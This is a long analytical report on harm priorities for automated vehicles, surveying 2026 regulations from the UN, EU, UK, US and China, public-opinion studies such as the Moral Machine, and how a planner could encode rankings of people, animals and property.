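A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems on June 24, 2026, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, while Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The draft's central requirement, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), is that the system must be free of unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human.

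Manufacturers demonstrate safety mainly with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and by monitoring their vehicles after sale. Japan's representative explained at a UN meeting that the rules rely on these methods more than on strict tests with pass marks, according to minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). None of the published summaries of the rules mentions a ranking of harms.

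The negotiators discussed unavoidable collisions. A proposal for the accompanying guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, would stop using a collision as an example of a failure to meet the requirements. Its rationale is that other road users cause some collisions, and that some are impossible for any vehicle to avoid, such as when somebody suddenly appears in front of it. This is fair to manufacturers, but it addresses whether the vehicle should have avoided the collision, not what it should hit when it can't avoid one.

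A standard based on a careful driver also gives little guidance in a dilemma. People admire careful drivers for seldom getting into one, and two equally careful drivers may react differently when they do. On the shopping street, most would probably brake in their lane, so a vehicle that braked would meet the standard even if swerving into the empty shop were safer for the pedestrian. The standard may also introduce a preference that European law forbids, since a driver may instinctively protect himself.

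Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets nearly the same standard. It requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at making the country's roads safer than they would be without such vehicles. The Act contains no ranking of harms, so any ranking would have to come from the principles, which ministers issued in draft in June 2026 and can revise more easily than the Act.

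A requirement that roads be safer overall doesn't specify who must benefit. The earlier rule that let cars swerve onto the sidewalk to save their passengers would meet this requirement, although it made people who only walk less safe. A non-subordination rule would at least give those people grounds to object.

In 2016, US federal guidance invited manufacturers to explain how their vehicles resolved conflicts between safety, mobility and obeying the law. The government dropped this item from its next guidance, in 2017. In January 2026, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), requested public comments on the draft UN technical regulation, partly to inform possible domestic action on how safely automated driving systems perform. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington, also describes the agency's continuing effort to reduce regulation of manufacturers,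 including a search for "vestigial" safety standards that no longer serve much purpose. Removing outdated equipment rules may be sensible, but it does not establish which harms a vehicle should avoid first.

China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on July 30, 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. It covers systems that expect a human to take over when asked and some that do not. If the human fails to respond, the vehicle must perform a minimum-risk maneuver, which can include changing lanes before it stops. The published summary contains no order of harms. *Automated Driving Systems* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) reports that at a UN meeting in January, China's representative described the national rules as based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

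### Whether an animal is a road user

In May 2026, UN negotiators discussed a proposal from Sentient Futures, an advocacy group for animals and other sentient beings, to include animals in the definition of "other road user". According to the minutes that GlobalAutoRegs reproduces, the experts noted that the draft already treated animals as relevant to driving, with a table that listed their behavior in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some pointed out that much depended on the definition and asked whether vehicles would have to respond to insects. The negotiators agreed to return to the proposal in Brussels in July.

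The standard of a careful driver partly answers the question about insects. Such a driver brakes for a dog if it is safe to do so and ignores a moth, but a written definition has to specify where the line falls. A later proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would interpret "other road user" as including sentient beings that may be in a vehicle's path but cannot be expected to behave predictably, such as children and animals. Because this interpretation depends on sentience, manufacturers could still disagree about whether it covers insects.

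Grouping animals with children makes sense for avoiding collisions, since neither reliably understands turn signals. A companion proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would list both among the objects relevant to safety, including when they are underneath the vehicle. Another proposal there would add animals to the examples of what vehicles encounter in test scenarios. A manufacturer would then find it harder to defend a safety case that left out animals such as cats.

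None of these proposals ranks animals above property or below people. This omission matters more once animals count as road users, because the duty to avoid unreasonable risk to road users would then cover a deer as well as the cyclist beside it. A hard swerve to save the deer might injure a passenger. Without a ranking, each manufacturer would have to decide how much danger to a person is acceptable to protect an animal. Rule 7 of the German commission gives priority to the person, which most of the experts probably took for granted.

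### Where governments agree

| Text | People over property | Animals | Personal characteristics | Inside versus outside | Numbers of victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Ethics Commission, 2017 (advice) | Yes, for any injury | Below people, not ranked against property | No distinctions | No sacrifice of uninvolved people | No offsetting, but general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable |
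| German Act, 2021, and decree, 2022 | Life has highest priority | Not ranked against property | No weighting | Outsiders not below occupants | Silent |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Life has highest priority | Not ranked against property | No weighting | Outsiders not below occupants | Silent |
| UN Regulation 185 and GTR 26, 2026 | Absent from published summaries | Behavior listed in the draft, no ranking in summaries | Absent from published summaries | Absent from published summaries | Absent from published summaries |
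| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| US federal rulemaking, 2026 | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| China, GB 44721:2026 | Absent from published summary | Absent from published summary | Absent from published summary | Absent from published summary | Absent from published summary |

Governments that have written priorities down have chosen the ones that are easiest to defend in public. Few politicians would argue that a car should value property above a life, or a young woman above an old man. In the Mercedes episode, the company quickly backed away from the suggestion that its customers come first. A rule on whether the number of victims should matter is harder to defend, because either answer would commit a government to a death it could be blamed for. Only the German commission tried to settle that question, and its members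 disagreed. Neither the German Act nor the European regulation includes a rule on it.

The German and European rows are also weaker evidence of agreement than they appear. The German Act grew out of the commission's report, and the European clauses use much the same language as the Act and its decree, so the rows are best seen as one tradition that spread rather than as three governments reaching the same conclusion separately. The spread still matters because the European regulation binds all the member states.

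Governments that have not stated these priorities may still share them. A British minister or an American regulator would surely agree that people matter more than property, but may think the point too obvious to write down or may not want to choose a number for the hard cases. Some may share the European expert group's view that preventing accidents and distributing risk fairly matter more than programming a response to rare dilemmas. The UN process shows that governments can reach international agreement without a ranking. Representatives of the European Union, China, the United States, Canada and Britain all welcomed the draft rules at a meeting in March 2026, although of these only the EU had put "people first" into its own vehicle regulation.

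### From the clause to the vehicle

A clause in a regulation affects what a vehicle does only if an authority can tell whether the vehicle complies. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), the European Commission's detailed advice for manufacturers and approval authorities, gives no guidance on point 2 of Annex II, which contains both emergency clauses. A first addendum dealt with safety management and remote operation. A second (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) covers testing, where advice on these clauses would have been most useful, but it also gives none on point 2. Manufacturers therefore have to decide for themselves what counts as subordinating a pedestrian to a passenger.

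Manufacturers also define their own criteria for acceptable safety. The regulation suggests one possible figure, 1 death per 10 million hours of operation, and Ciuffo and colleagues explain that this includes all road users who die in accidents involving the vehicles. A company running 1,500 vehicles for ten hours a day would log about 5.5 million hours a year and could meet the target with roughly one death every two years. The target is the same whether the dead are passengers or pedestrians, so a fleet that always protected its passengers first could meet it. With about five deaths in a decade, nobody could detect that preference from the casualties.

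Under the approval procedure, the manufacturer's safety analysis must cover how the system decides on emergency maneuvers, and the authority can inspect confidential material at the company's offices. According to Ciuffo and colleagues, the authority then spot-checks whether the safety argument is understandable and logical and whether the system implements it. It also runs or observes tests. An inspector could use these powers to ask for a simulation in which the car must hit either a wall or a pedestrian, and then vary the danger to the passenger, but the two emergency clauses don't require this. None of the collision-avoidance tests that the European Commission added for automated parking forces a choice between two harms. In these tests, the examiner puts an object in or near the vehicle's path or moves one toward it.

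Crash records also reveal little about how a vehicle chose between harms. Under the European Commission's rules, the vehicle must store when an emergency maneuver began, whether it detected a collision, where this happened, which software version was running and, where appropriate, the reason for the event. It does not have to store the maneuvers it considered and rejected. If the car hit a pedestrian, an investigator could learn from the required data that it had braked, but not whether, to protect its passenger, it had ruled out steering into a wall.

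With a hand-coded planner, the investigator could at least read the code and look for a higher weight on occupants. A learned model trained on human driving might protect its passengers first because the drivers in its data did. The non-subordination clause makes no exception for a preference the developers did not intend. But proving a breach would require repeated tests that vary only people's positions and the dangers they face. The regulation does not prescribe such tests for either kind of system.

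## What surveys find people want

German and European law leaves open whether a vehicle should consider the number of potential victims, and most other governments have published no ranking of harms. Researchers have surveyed the public about both numbers and rankings. The answers depend heavily on the question, especially on whether respondents have to choose a victim.

### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

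Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys of US residents for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. They recruited respondents through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them 25 cents each.

In a survey of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for an automated car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Another survey, of 451 people, varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved. The 23% might mean that most people put passengers first, which manufacturers may not do under the European non-subordination rule. But the car in these scenarios kills the pedestrian by driving on and the passenger by swerving, so some respondents may have wanted it to stay on course.

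The researchers then asked 259 people to imagine themselves in the car with someone else, such as a family member. Respondents still tended to rate the sacrifice as moral, but they didn't want to own a car that would make it. On a scale up to 100, their median likelihood of buying a car that always protected its passengers was 50, compared with 19 for a car that minimized casualties. A survey of 267 people had a similar result. Respondents divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. The median share for a car that would kill its passenger to save ten people was 50 when they judged its morality, 50 when they thought about other people's cars, and 33 when they thought about buying such a car themselves.

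Governments often deal with this kind of free-riding by making everyone follow the same rule, as with vaccination. Respondents also disliked this approach for automated cars. Among 393 people, the median likelihood of buying an automated car was 59 without a regulation requiring it to minimize casualties and 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that such a regulation could cause more deaths overall if it delayed the switch to safer cars.

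That is a real risk, but these figures are weak evidence of its size. Respondents in 2015 were guessing whether they would buy a car that was not yet for sale, and the researchers warned that attitudes might change. The question also assumes that people own the car. Someone who hails a driverless taxi can refuse the ride, but probably thinks less about its crash settings than a respondent who has just read about a crash in which those settings would kill them.

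### Forty million forced choices

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 39.61 million decisions that people from 233 countries and territories made on the Moral Machine website. The website showed visitors accidents in sets of 13. For each accident, they chose whether an automated car should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Each group had one to five members, who could be people, dogs or cats.

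The site varied nine features of the accidents. Six were the victims' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The other three were whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the victims were inside the car, and whether saving a group required a swerve. The researchers used conjoint analysis to estimate how much each feature changed a group's chance of being spared, averaged over the other features.

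Visitors most strongly preferred to spare people over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. When either a younger or an older group had to die, visitors spared the younger one roughly three times in four, which made young characters 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones. They had a moderate preference for pedestrians who were crossing legally, and a weak one for pedestrians over passengers. They also favored women, fit people and people of higher status.

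The researchers grouped 130 countries by their answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists mainly of Latin America, France and places with French influence. The preference for the young was strongest in the Southern cluster and much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the other two. The Southern cluster also had a much weaker preference for people over pets. Visitors from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers.

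The visitors chose to take part, so they do not represent their countries' populations. PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?* notes that large parts of Africa, South America, Asia and the Middle East are blank on the study's map. It also quotes a technology executive who points out that the site's only animals were pets, although cows are sacred in a few Asian countries. Awad and colleagues are somewhat reassured because culturally similar countries gave similar answers. This suggests that visitors did not click at random, but it cannot show what people who never visited the site would have chosen.

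People might also behave differently when driving than when clicking on a cartoon. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) had participants drive a car in virtual reality toward figures they could not all avoid. Participants generally spared as many as possible. Other features, including whether some of the figures stood on a sidewalk, had limited influence. This is hard to reconcile with the German commission's rule against sacrificing uninvolved people. *How does the method change what we measure?* compared virtual reality with written surveys and found broadly comparable results, so the medium seems to matter little. However, both kinds of study make people choose who gets hit.

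### Adding a third answer

Someone who thinks a car should ignore sex can't say so in a survey that only offers a choice between killing the man and killing the woman. Bigman and Gray tested how much this matters in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020). They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples designed to resemble the national populations. About half had to choose between two groups, as on the Moral Machine, and the rest could also say that the car should treat both groups equally.

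The people who had to choose gave much the same answers as the Moral Machine's visitors. For example, 87.7% would save women over men. But when equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it. About 80% wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Moral Machine researchers Awad, Dsouza and colleagues object to the wording because the first two options included the word "kill" and the third did not. The third option could just as accurately have been that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse.

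Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection. They asked another 843 Americans whether the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted it to ignore sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, and 53.1% now wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. The second group was a different kind of sample, so the wording may not explain the whole drop.

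Awad and colleagues also published data from sliders that visitors could adjust after making their choices. One slider ran from saving younger lives to saving older ones, and its midpoint meant treating them equally. Among 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the most common position was the midpoint for sex, fitness, status, passengers versus pedestrians, and swerving versus staying on course. But users strongly favored people over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and lawful pedestrians over jaywalkers. Their stated preferences clearly differed from their choices only on status, where their choices had favored the rich.

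The sliders are good evidence that the preference for children is not due only to the lack of a neutral option. But they are an imperfect test, because each slider started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices, and people tend to stay near a starting point. The users had also just spent several minutes deciding which characters should die.

Bigman and Gray then asked 993 Americans to choose between two cars. One would consider only features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger, and the other would also consider age, sex and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9% of respondents. This is strong evidence that people oppose a car that ranks people by all three characteristics, but weaker evidence about age alone, because respondents who wanted to protect children could do so only by choosing a car that also considered sex and status.

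Because treating people equally does not tell a car where to steer, a more recent survey by Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman replaced the equal-treatment option with specific rules. Participants considered dilemmas between a child and an elderly person, a doctor and a homeless person, and a man and a woman. In each, they could choose which person to save or have the car follow a rule that ignored who the two people were. The rule was to choose at random, to alternate between swerving and staying on course, or to stay on course every time. Impartiality was again the main preference, and staying on course was the most attractive way to achieve it.

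Staying on course is convenient for engineers because it resembles Hölzer's recommended default of braking in the lane, but it is sometimes a bad rule. The researchers describe a car heading for a mother and her child, where swerving either way would save one of them and driving on would kill both. Few people would want the car to drive on for the sake of impartiality, so the rule would need an exception for deaths that the car can avoid without endangering anyone else.

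### When nobody is certain to be hurt

Real vehicles have to act on probabilities of harm. In four experiments, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021, *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*) asked people to program a car to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Most chose the pedestrians, but the perceived risk of injury affected their choices. A rule based only on who is in danger, and not on how much danger they are in, would therefore leave out something people care about.

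*How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reports two studies with 1,638 participants, who chose whether a car should brake in its lane or swerve (Lab Manager, *To Crash or Swerve?*). In some situations participants knew only the probabilities of the outcomes, and in others they did not know even those. The researchers describe the result as a preference for defaults, in this case staying in the lane. This fits what Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman found when deaths were certain, so the preference does not seem to depend on the artificial certainty of a trolley case.

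Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, studied driving outside emergencies. They showed a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany a self-driving car traveling between two other road users and asked each person to move it left or right to where they thought it should drive. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved. The closer the car was to the vehicle on one side, the more likely it was to hit that vehicle, and the overall chance of a collision was lowest in the middle.

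People moved the car toward the vehicle with fewer people inside, whereas they would have put it in the middle if they only wanted to avoid collisions. The shift was modest. On a scale where the middle is 50, the researchers' fitted line puts the average position at about 61 when one vehicle held five people and the other held one. A rule that gave the larger group's safety strict priority would have moved the car all the way toward the smaller group. As a group, the respondents traded one risk against the other, though the same average could come from a few people who followed that rule and many who chose the middle.

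The respondents behaved in much the same way when they imagined themselves inside the self-driving car, even though moving away from the middle made their own death more likely. To check that people had understood this, Krügel and Uhl asked 108 of them where a collision was least likely, and 92% correctly chose the middle. The result contrasts with the reluctance that Bonnefon and colleagues found. People may be much more willing to accept a small extra risk for others than to buy a car that would certainly kill them in some imagined crash. However, the small risk in this study was also imaginary.

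### How far the answers support a strict order

| Choice | Moral Machine, forced choice | Moral Machine, sliders | Bigman and Gray, equal treatment allowed | German and EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People or animals | Strongly people | Strongly people | Not asked | Human life has highest priority |
| More or fewer lives | Strongly more | Strongly more | More | Silent |
| Young or old | Strongly young | Strongly young | Equal | No weighting |
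| Lawful or unlawful pedestrians | Moderately lawful | Strongly lawful | Depends on wording | Silent |
| Higher or lower status | Higher | Equal | Equal | No weighting |
| Women or men | Weakly women | Equal | Equal | No weighting |
| Pedestrians or passengers | Weakly pedestrians | Equal | Equal | Pedestrians not below passengers |

Putting people before animals has the broadest support, but the surveys do not show that people want this priority to be strict. The Moral Machine included no dilemma with one person against more than five animals, and none with a person's bruise against a dog's life. When characters appeared alone, visitors spared criminals less often than dogs. The method, conjoint analysis, could not have revealed a strict ranking anyway, because it estimates each feature's average effect, and averages look similar whether each person weighs the features or follows a simple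 rule.

None of these surveys asked about property. Most people would surely put a life before a shop window, but that does not show how much damage they would accept to reduce a small risk of injury, which designers need to know.

The preference for sparing children conflicts with German and European Union law, which forbids weighting people by personal characteristics. The conflict may be smaller in practice than it looks. Someone who chooses to save the child in a forced-choice survey may mainly want cars to be careful around children, and the law still lets a car slow down near a playground.

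The public has a clear preference about how the number of people at risk should affect a car's choice, but the law has none. Awad and colleagues read Rule 9 of the German commission as leaving open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. This is a generous reading, since the rule bans offsetting victims against one another.

The preference for saving more lives may also be weaker than the forced choices suggest. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) described crashes in cars whose control was shared by a human and a machine. When one of the two wrongly took over and killed a pedestrian who would otherwise have lived, respondents blamed that driver about 60 points more than the one who made no mistake. When the driver who took over killed five people instead of one, the difference was only about 12 points. Many people seem to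 think that saving the larger group is better, but not that failing to do so is a serious wrong. A designer following these views would give some weight to the number of lives saved, but would have no reason to put it at the top of a strict order.

### Rules, common sense and who should set the standard

All these studies surveyed people's views on what a car should do. Some of the evidence also bears on whether people would rather have it follow a fixed public rule or use its own judgment, although none of the studies included that question.

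People seem uneasy about machines making moral decisions. Endeavors' *Machine Morality* reports Bigman's explanation that people think machines lack a "complete mind". That is a reason to distrust learned judgment in a dilemma, but it doesn't necessarily favor a ranking of victims, because someone who thinks a car shouldn't make moral choices may prefer that it simply brake.

The most relevant recent study comes from Britain, where ministers have to write safety principles based on the standard of a "careful and competent" driver. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers met separately to hear from an expert, discuss road scenarios and sort examples of safety evidence.

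Participants wanted the government to set the standard and independent bodies to check it. None suggested leaving this to companies, and many objected unprompted to manufacturers "marking their own homework". When asked afterward which evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, and only 6 chose a clear explanation of how the system works and handles risk. Publishing a harm ordering is therefore unlikely to win people's trust by itself. They may care more that somebody independent has tested the vehicle.

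Participants were less consistent about rules. Many found the phrase "careful and competent" too vague and asked for concrete, measurable criteria. One said the room held "15 different opinions about what it means". But people also wanted automated vehicles to have common sense and intuition. Some rural non-drivers expected the vehicles to follow the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to road rules, exactly. Rural drivers wanted them to cross road markings when safety required it, and worried that rigid rule-following would frustrate other drivers. One group of urban drivers said a vehicle would need to manage moral decisions, but didn't specify how.

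These wishes are compatible if the public standard defines good driving and leaves the vehicle some freedom in how to achieve it. On this reading, people want a written test more than a written program, and a learned model could pass that test as well as a hand-coded one could. But the workshops did not cover a ranking of harms, so this reading is an inference from what people said about ordinary driving.

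Over the course of the workshops, the share of participants who thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles rose from 38% to 73%. Much of the change came once they learned that the phrase meant a standard well above the average driver. The sample was too small to establish what the country thinks, and a workshop that a government department commissions about its own benchmark may nudge people toward accepting it. Even so, the result shows that a quick answer to an unfamiliar phrase may reveal little. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* (2026), the findings will inform the safety principles.

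The Department for Transport also asked for written evidence. Its *Automated vehicles* (2026) summarizes 80 responses, mostly from organizations, with 15 from individuals. A small number argued that the use of the principles should face more democratic scrutiny. This differs from wanting a regulator instead of a company in charge, because a minister can issue principles with very little public debate.

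The study of blame in shared-control crashes gives governments another reason to act. When both the human at the wheel and the machine failed to prevent a death, respondents blamed the machine less than the human. Awad, Levine and colleagues argue that juries might therefore be too lenient with manufacturers, and that national safety laws might work better than waiting for lawsuits. The argument is weaker for driverless taxis and delivery vehicles, because people blamed the car and its maker more when a fully automated car made the same mistake.

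There is less evidence about robots other than cars. In *When I Choose for You*, Wiedemann, Marchesi and Wykowska asked 20 people to choose on behalf of another person in 42 moral dilemmas, such as whether to tell a dying patient the truth. The researchers plan to repeat the experiment with a robot in place of the person being chosen for. They cite earlier work suggesting that people expect robots, more than humans, to sacrifice one person to save many. If so, designers should be careful about applying surveys on human conduct to care robots.

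### Whether public preference should bind designers

Awad and colleagues argue that public opinion matters because any agreement among ethicists on how automated cars should behave would be useless if people rejected it and refused to use the cars. They also expect a strong backlash the first time an automated car sacrifices a child to save an adult, and think policymakers who give children no special status should be ready to explain why.

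One reply is that popular preferences can be unjust. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if the Moral Machine made people choose between Black and white victims. The results might reveal racial bias, but nobody would conclude that cars should discriminate by race. Similarly, in the data the Moral Machine did collect, visitors from countries with more economic inequality favored high-status characters more strongly. A manufacturer that copied local preferences would protect poor people least in the places where they were already worst off.

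Another objection is that people's preferences may be too unsettled to follow. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) warns against drawing early conclusions from public surveys, and cites the gap between the cars people approve of and those they would buy. Awad and colleagues concede in their reply to Bigman and Gray that different methods may bring out different parts of "fragmented, inconsistent preferences". If a majority for equal treatment can shrink by 20 points when a few words change, promising to follow the majority does not yet commit a designer to anything definite.

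The Moral Machine researchers never proposed putting the results straight into cars, which is a fair answer to both objections. They write that public preferences should not necessarily be the main arbiter of policy, but that policymakers should know about them. *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* similarly calls for a mix of ethically grounded principles and socially shared ones. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle which should take priority when they conflict, as they do over age.

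The argument from acceptance doesn't settle such conflicts either, because it gives the most influence to the people who decide whether to buy or ride in the cars. Awad and colleagues note that their sample may resemble the internet-connected people likely to adopt driverless cars early. That makes the sample more useful for predicting sales, but a pedestrian who never rides in one of these cars still bears some of the risk and can't avoid it by declining to buy one. A non-subordination rule protects that pedestrian even if most customers would prefer a car that put its passengers first.

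An elected parliament passed the German ban on weighing personal characteristics, and most people chose equal treatment when it was offered, so the dispute over age is not simply between the public and the experts. Lawmakers can reasonably give more weight to a principle people endorse when asked directly than to a pattern statisticians extract from people's forced choices.

Public opinion should carry more weight on questions that moral principle and decision theory don't settle, such as how much extra risk to people is acceptable to prevent a given amount of property damage. Surveys could ask about this directly, with realistic probabilities and prices, and could include people who only walk past the vehicles. The British workshops suggest that respondents should have time to learn about the subject before they answer.

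## Defining the harms and building the order into a planner

Suppose a city adopts the rule "people before property" for delivery vehicles, and an engineer has to build it into the automated driving system (ADS). The engineer must still decide what counts as a person, how bad each injury is, how far to follow the consequences of a crash, and what to do when the camera is wrong.

### Classes and severities

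The engineer first has to list the classes of things that could be harmed. People include passengers, cyclists and someone lying in the road under a blanket. Property ranges from a traffic cone to a shopfront, and presumably includes the vehicle itself. Animals are harder to place. Rule 7 of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving ranks them with property, below people. In explaining its rules, however, the commission added that if nobody can be injured, protecting "highly developed animals" should always take priority over avoiding simple, calculable damage to property. That surely includes dogs and excludes moths, but the engineer still has to decide about pigeons and hens, and the vehicle has to be able to distinguish a hen from a plastic bag on camera.

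*Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (Goodall, 2014) gives an early formula in which the vehicle scores each path by its expected harm, using a severity for every possible outcome. Goodall considered the outcomes and their probabilities the hardest part technically, and the severities the hardest part morally, because they put death, injury and property damage on one scale. A ranking avoids only part of the moral problem, since the program never has to weigh injury against property damage but still has to weigh injury against death.

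In Goodall's example, an automated vehicle is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus drifts into its lane. The vehicle can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash, or hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate one. It can also try to squeeze past, which avoids a crash if the bus returns to its lane and otherwise causes a severe one. Every option endangers people, so "people before property" doesn't help. If a severe crash counts for 10 points and the bus has a 20% chance of returning to its lane, squeezing past has an expected score of 8. The vehicle should then hit the bus if a moderate crash counts for less than 8 points, and squeeze past if it counts for more.

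One solution is to add levels. The Commission briefly sketched a longer order, in which a vehicle accepts property damage to avoid injury and injury to avoid death, and minimizes the number of people hurt or killed. But if each level takes strict priority over the one below, a maneuver that lowers the chance of a death by one in a million ranks above one that spares ten people broken legs.

The alternative to a fixed order is to score every harm to a person on a single scale. If a death counts for 1,000 points, a broken leg for 50 and a bruise for 1, then 21 broken legs outweigh a death, and so do 1,001 bruises. Many people will find the comparison with bruises repugnant, and a designer could prevent it by capping the total for minor injuries. A single scale still seems better for a vehicle, because most of its decisions involve small probabilities of harm. People accept tiny risks of death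 for benefits that matter much less than a life whenever they get into a car.

The engineer must also decide which injuries to leave out. Goodall points out that a literal ban on harming people would forbid sudden braking, which can give passengers whiplash, even when it would avoid a collision. The medical maxim "do no harm" has the same problem, because a surgical robot must be free to make an incision but not to cut an artery carelessly. The robot could not learn the difference from tissue damage alone, so its designers would have to specify which injuries are part of the operation.

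### The tanker and the power cut

Invented figures illustrate how an engineer would have to handle the Commission's two difficult cases, the oil spill from a road tanker and the collapse of a city's power grid.

The delivery vehicle can brake, with a 5% chance of injuring a pedestrian, or swerve into a parked tanker, with a 1% chance of injuring someone in the impact. If the program counts only injuries from the impact, it swerves. But the impact also has a 10% chance of rupturing the tank, and a spill would injure four people on average, through fire or skidding cars. That adds 0.4 expected injuries to the swerve. If the program counts these injuries too, it brakes under the same rule, "people before property".

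The power cut is harder because the injuries happen further away, at dark junctions or in homes where medical equipment stops working. Suppose a blackout would injure 50 people. Hitting an ordinary roadside cabinet, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of bringing down the grid, would add 0.0005 expected injuries from the blackout, while hitting a major substation, with a 1 in 10 chance, would add 5. A camera image may not show how important an installation is, so the engineer would need a map from the grid operator, which has good security reasons not to share one.

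The tracing of consequences needs a limit, or the program would have to account for effects as remote as whether the ambulance it summons will be needed elsewhere. The Commission confined the absolute preference for people to "appraisable consequential damage", meaning consequences that can be assessed. This limit is sensible, but it depends on the equipment. A manufacturer that doesn't buy a map of dangerous sites can assess fewer consequences, and so is responsible for fewer, unless a regulator sets a minimum.

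The Commission kept the rule despite these cases because engineers could implement it, whereas a full assessment of the consequences was not yet technically feasible. Such an assessment would have been better than this crude rule, but keeping the rule was reasonable in 2017.

The choice is less stark now that cameras recognize more kinds of object. An engineer can keep the order and give each kind an estimate of how many people would be injured if it were destroyed. The estimate would be zero for a traffic cone and high for a tanker with hazard plates, and the program would add it to the injuries at the top of the list. The engineer can then handle each new counterexample by adding an entry to the table of estimates, without changing the ranking.

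### Harmed compared with what?

A program that counts harms also needs a baseline, because people are harmed only if they end up worse off than in some other situation. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, illustrate this with an automated car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. It could alert Bob, who is in the driver's seat, but it would then give him ten seconds to react, and the crash is eight seconds away. The car instead steers into the safety fence, injuring him. If it had done nothing, both drivers would have suffered much worse injuries. Bob says the car harmed him, and that with a warning he could have swerved through the oncoming lane and back without getting hurt.

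They define an event as harming someone if it causes an outcome whose utility for that person is below a default level. Suppose Bob's utility is 100 if he is unhurt, 70 if he hits the fence and 20 if he hits the stationary car (these numbers are invented). If the default is a safe journey, with a utility of 100, then hitting the fence leaves him below it and he may have been harmed. If the default is what would have happened had the car done nothing, with a utility of 20, then hitting the fence leaves him above it and he was not harmed.

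The definition also requires someone to specify the alternative to which the car's action is compared. Steering into the fence left Bob better off than if the car had done nothing. But if he is right about his driving, it left him worse off than if the car had alerted him.

Beckers and colleagues leave open which default is correct in general, and they count it as an advantage that their definition shows where people disagree. They describe a patient who dies because an automated system overlooked an operable tumor. The family and the hospital can agree on every medical fact and still use different defaults. The family compares the death with what a human doctor would probably have achieved. The hospital argues that using the system was the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other results the policy could have produced.

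A court can settle such a dispute afterward, but a planner needs its default before it starts. On the shopping street, a vehicle that did nothing would hit the pedestrian hard. If that outcome were the default, any lighter injury would count as an improvement rather than a harm, and the vehicle would have no reason to brake any harder. The default for measuring injuries should therefore be an unhurt person.

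The engineer needs both baselines, because the do-nothing comparison is still useful for applying the Commission's rule against sacrificing uninvolved people. To follow that rule, the program must identify who was already in danger. A reasonable test is whether a person would have been safe if the vehicle had simply braked in its lane.

Care robots also need a baseline for judging harm. If a robot stops halfway through lifting a patient out of bed, the patient is no worse off than a second earlier, but is left hanging in the air, which is worse than never having been lifted. Once a care robot has begun a task, it should compare the patient's situation with what it would have been if the robot had never started. Otherwise, the robot could abandon people at the worst moment without this counting as harm.

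### When the sensors are wrong

All of this assumes that the vehicle has correctly identified what is in front of it. A perception system usually produces probabilities, but many programs then keep only the most likely label. Suppose the system gives a shape in the road a 97% chance of being an empty cardboard box and a 3% chance of being a box with a child playing inside. If the planner receives only the label "empty box", it drives over the shape to avoid denting a parked car. If it receives the probabilities, it can calculate that driving on has up to a 3% chance of injuring a child, and that swerving into the parked car is better if doing so has only a 0.5% chance of hurting someone.

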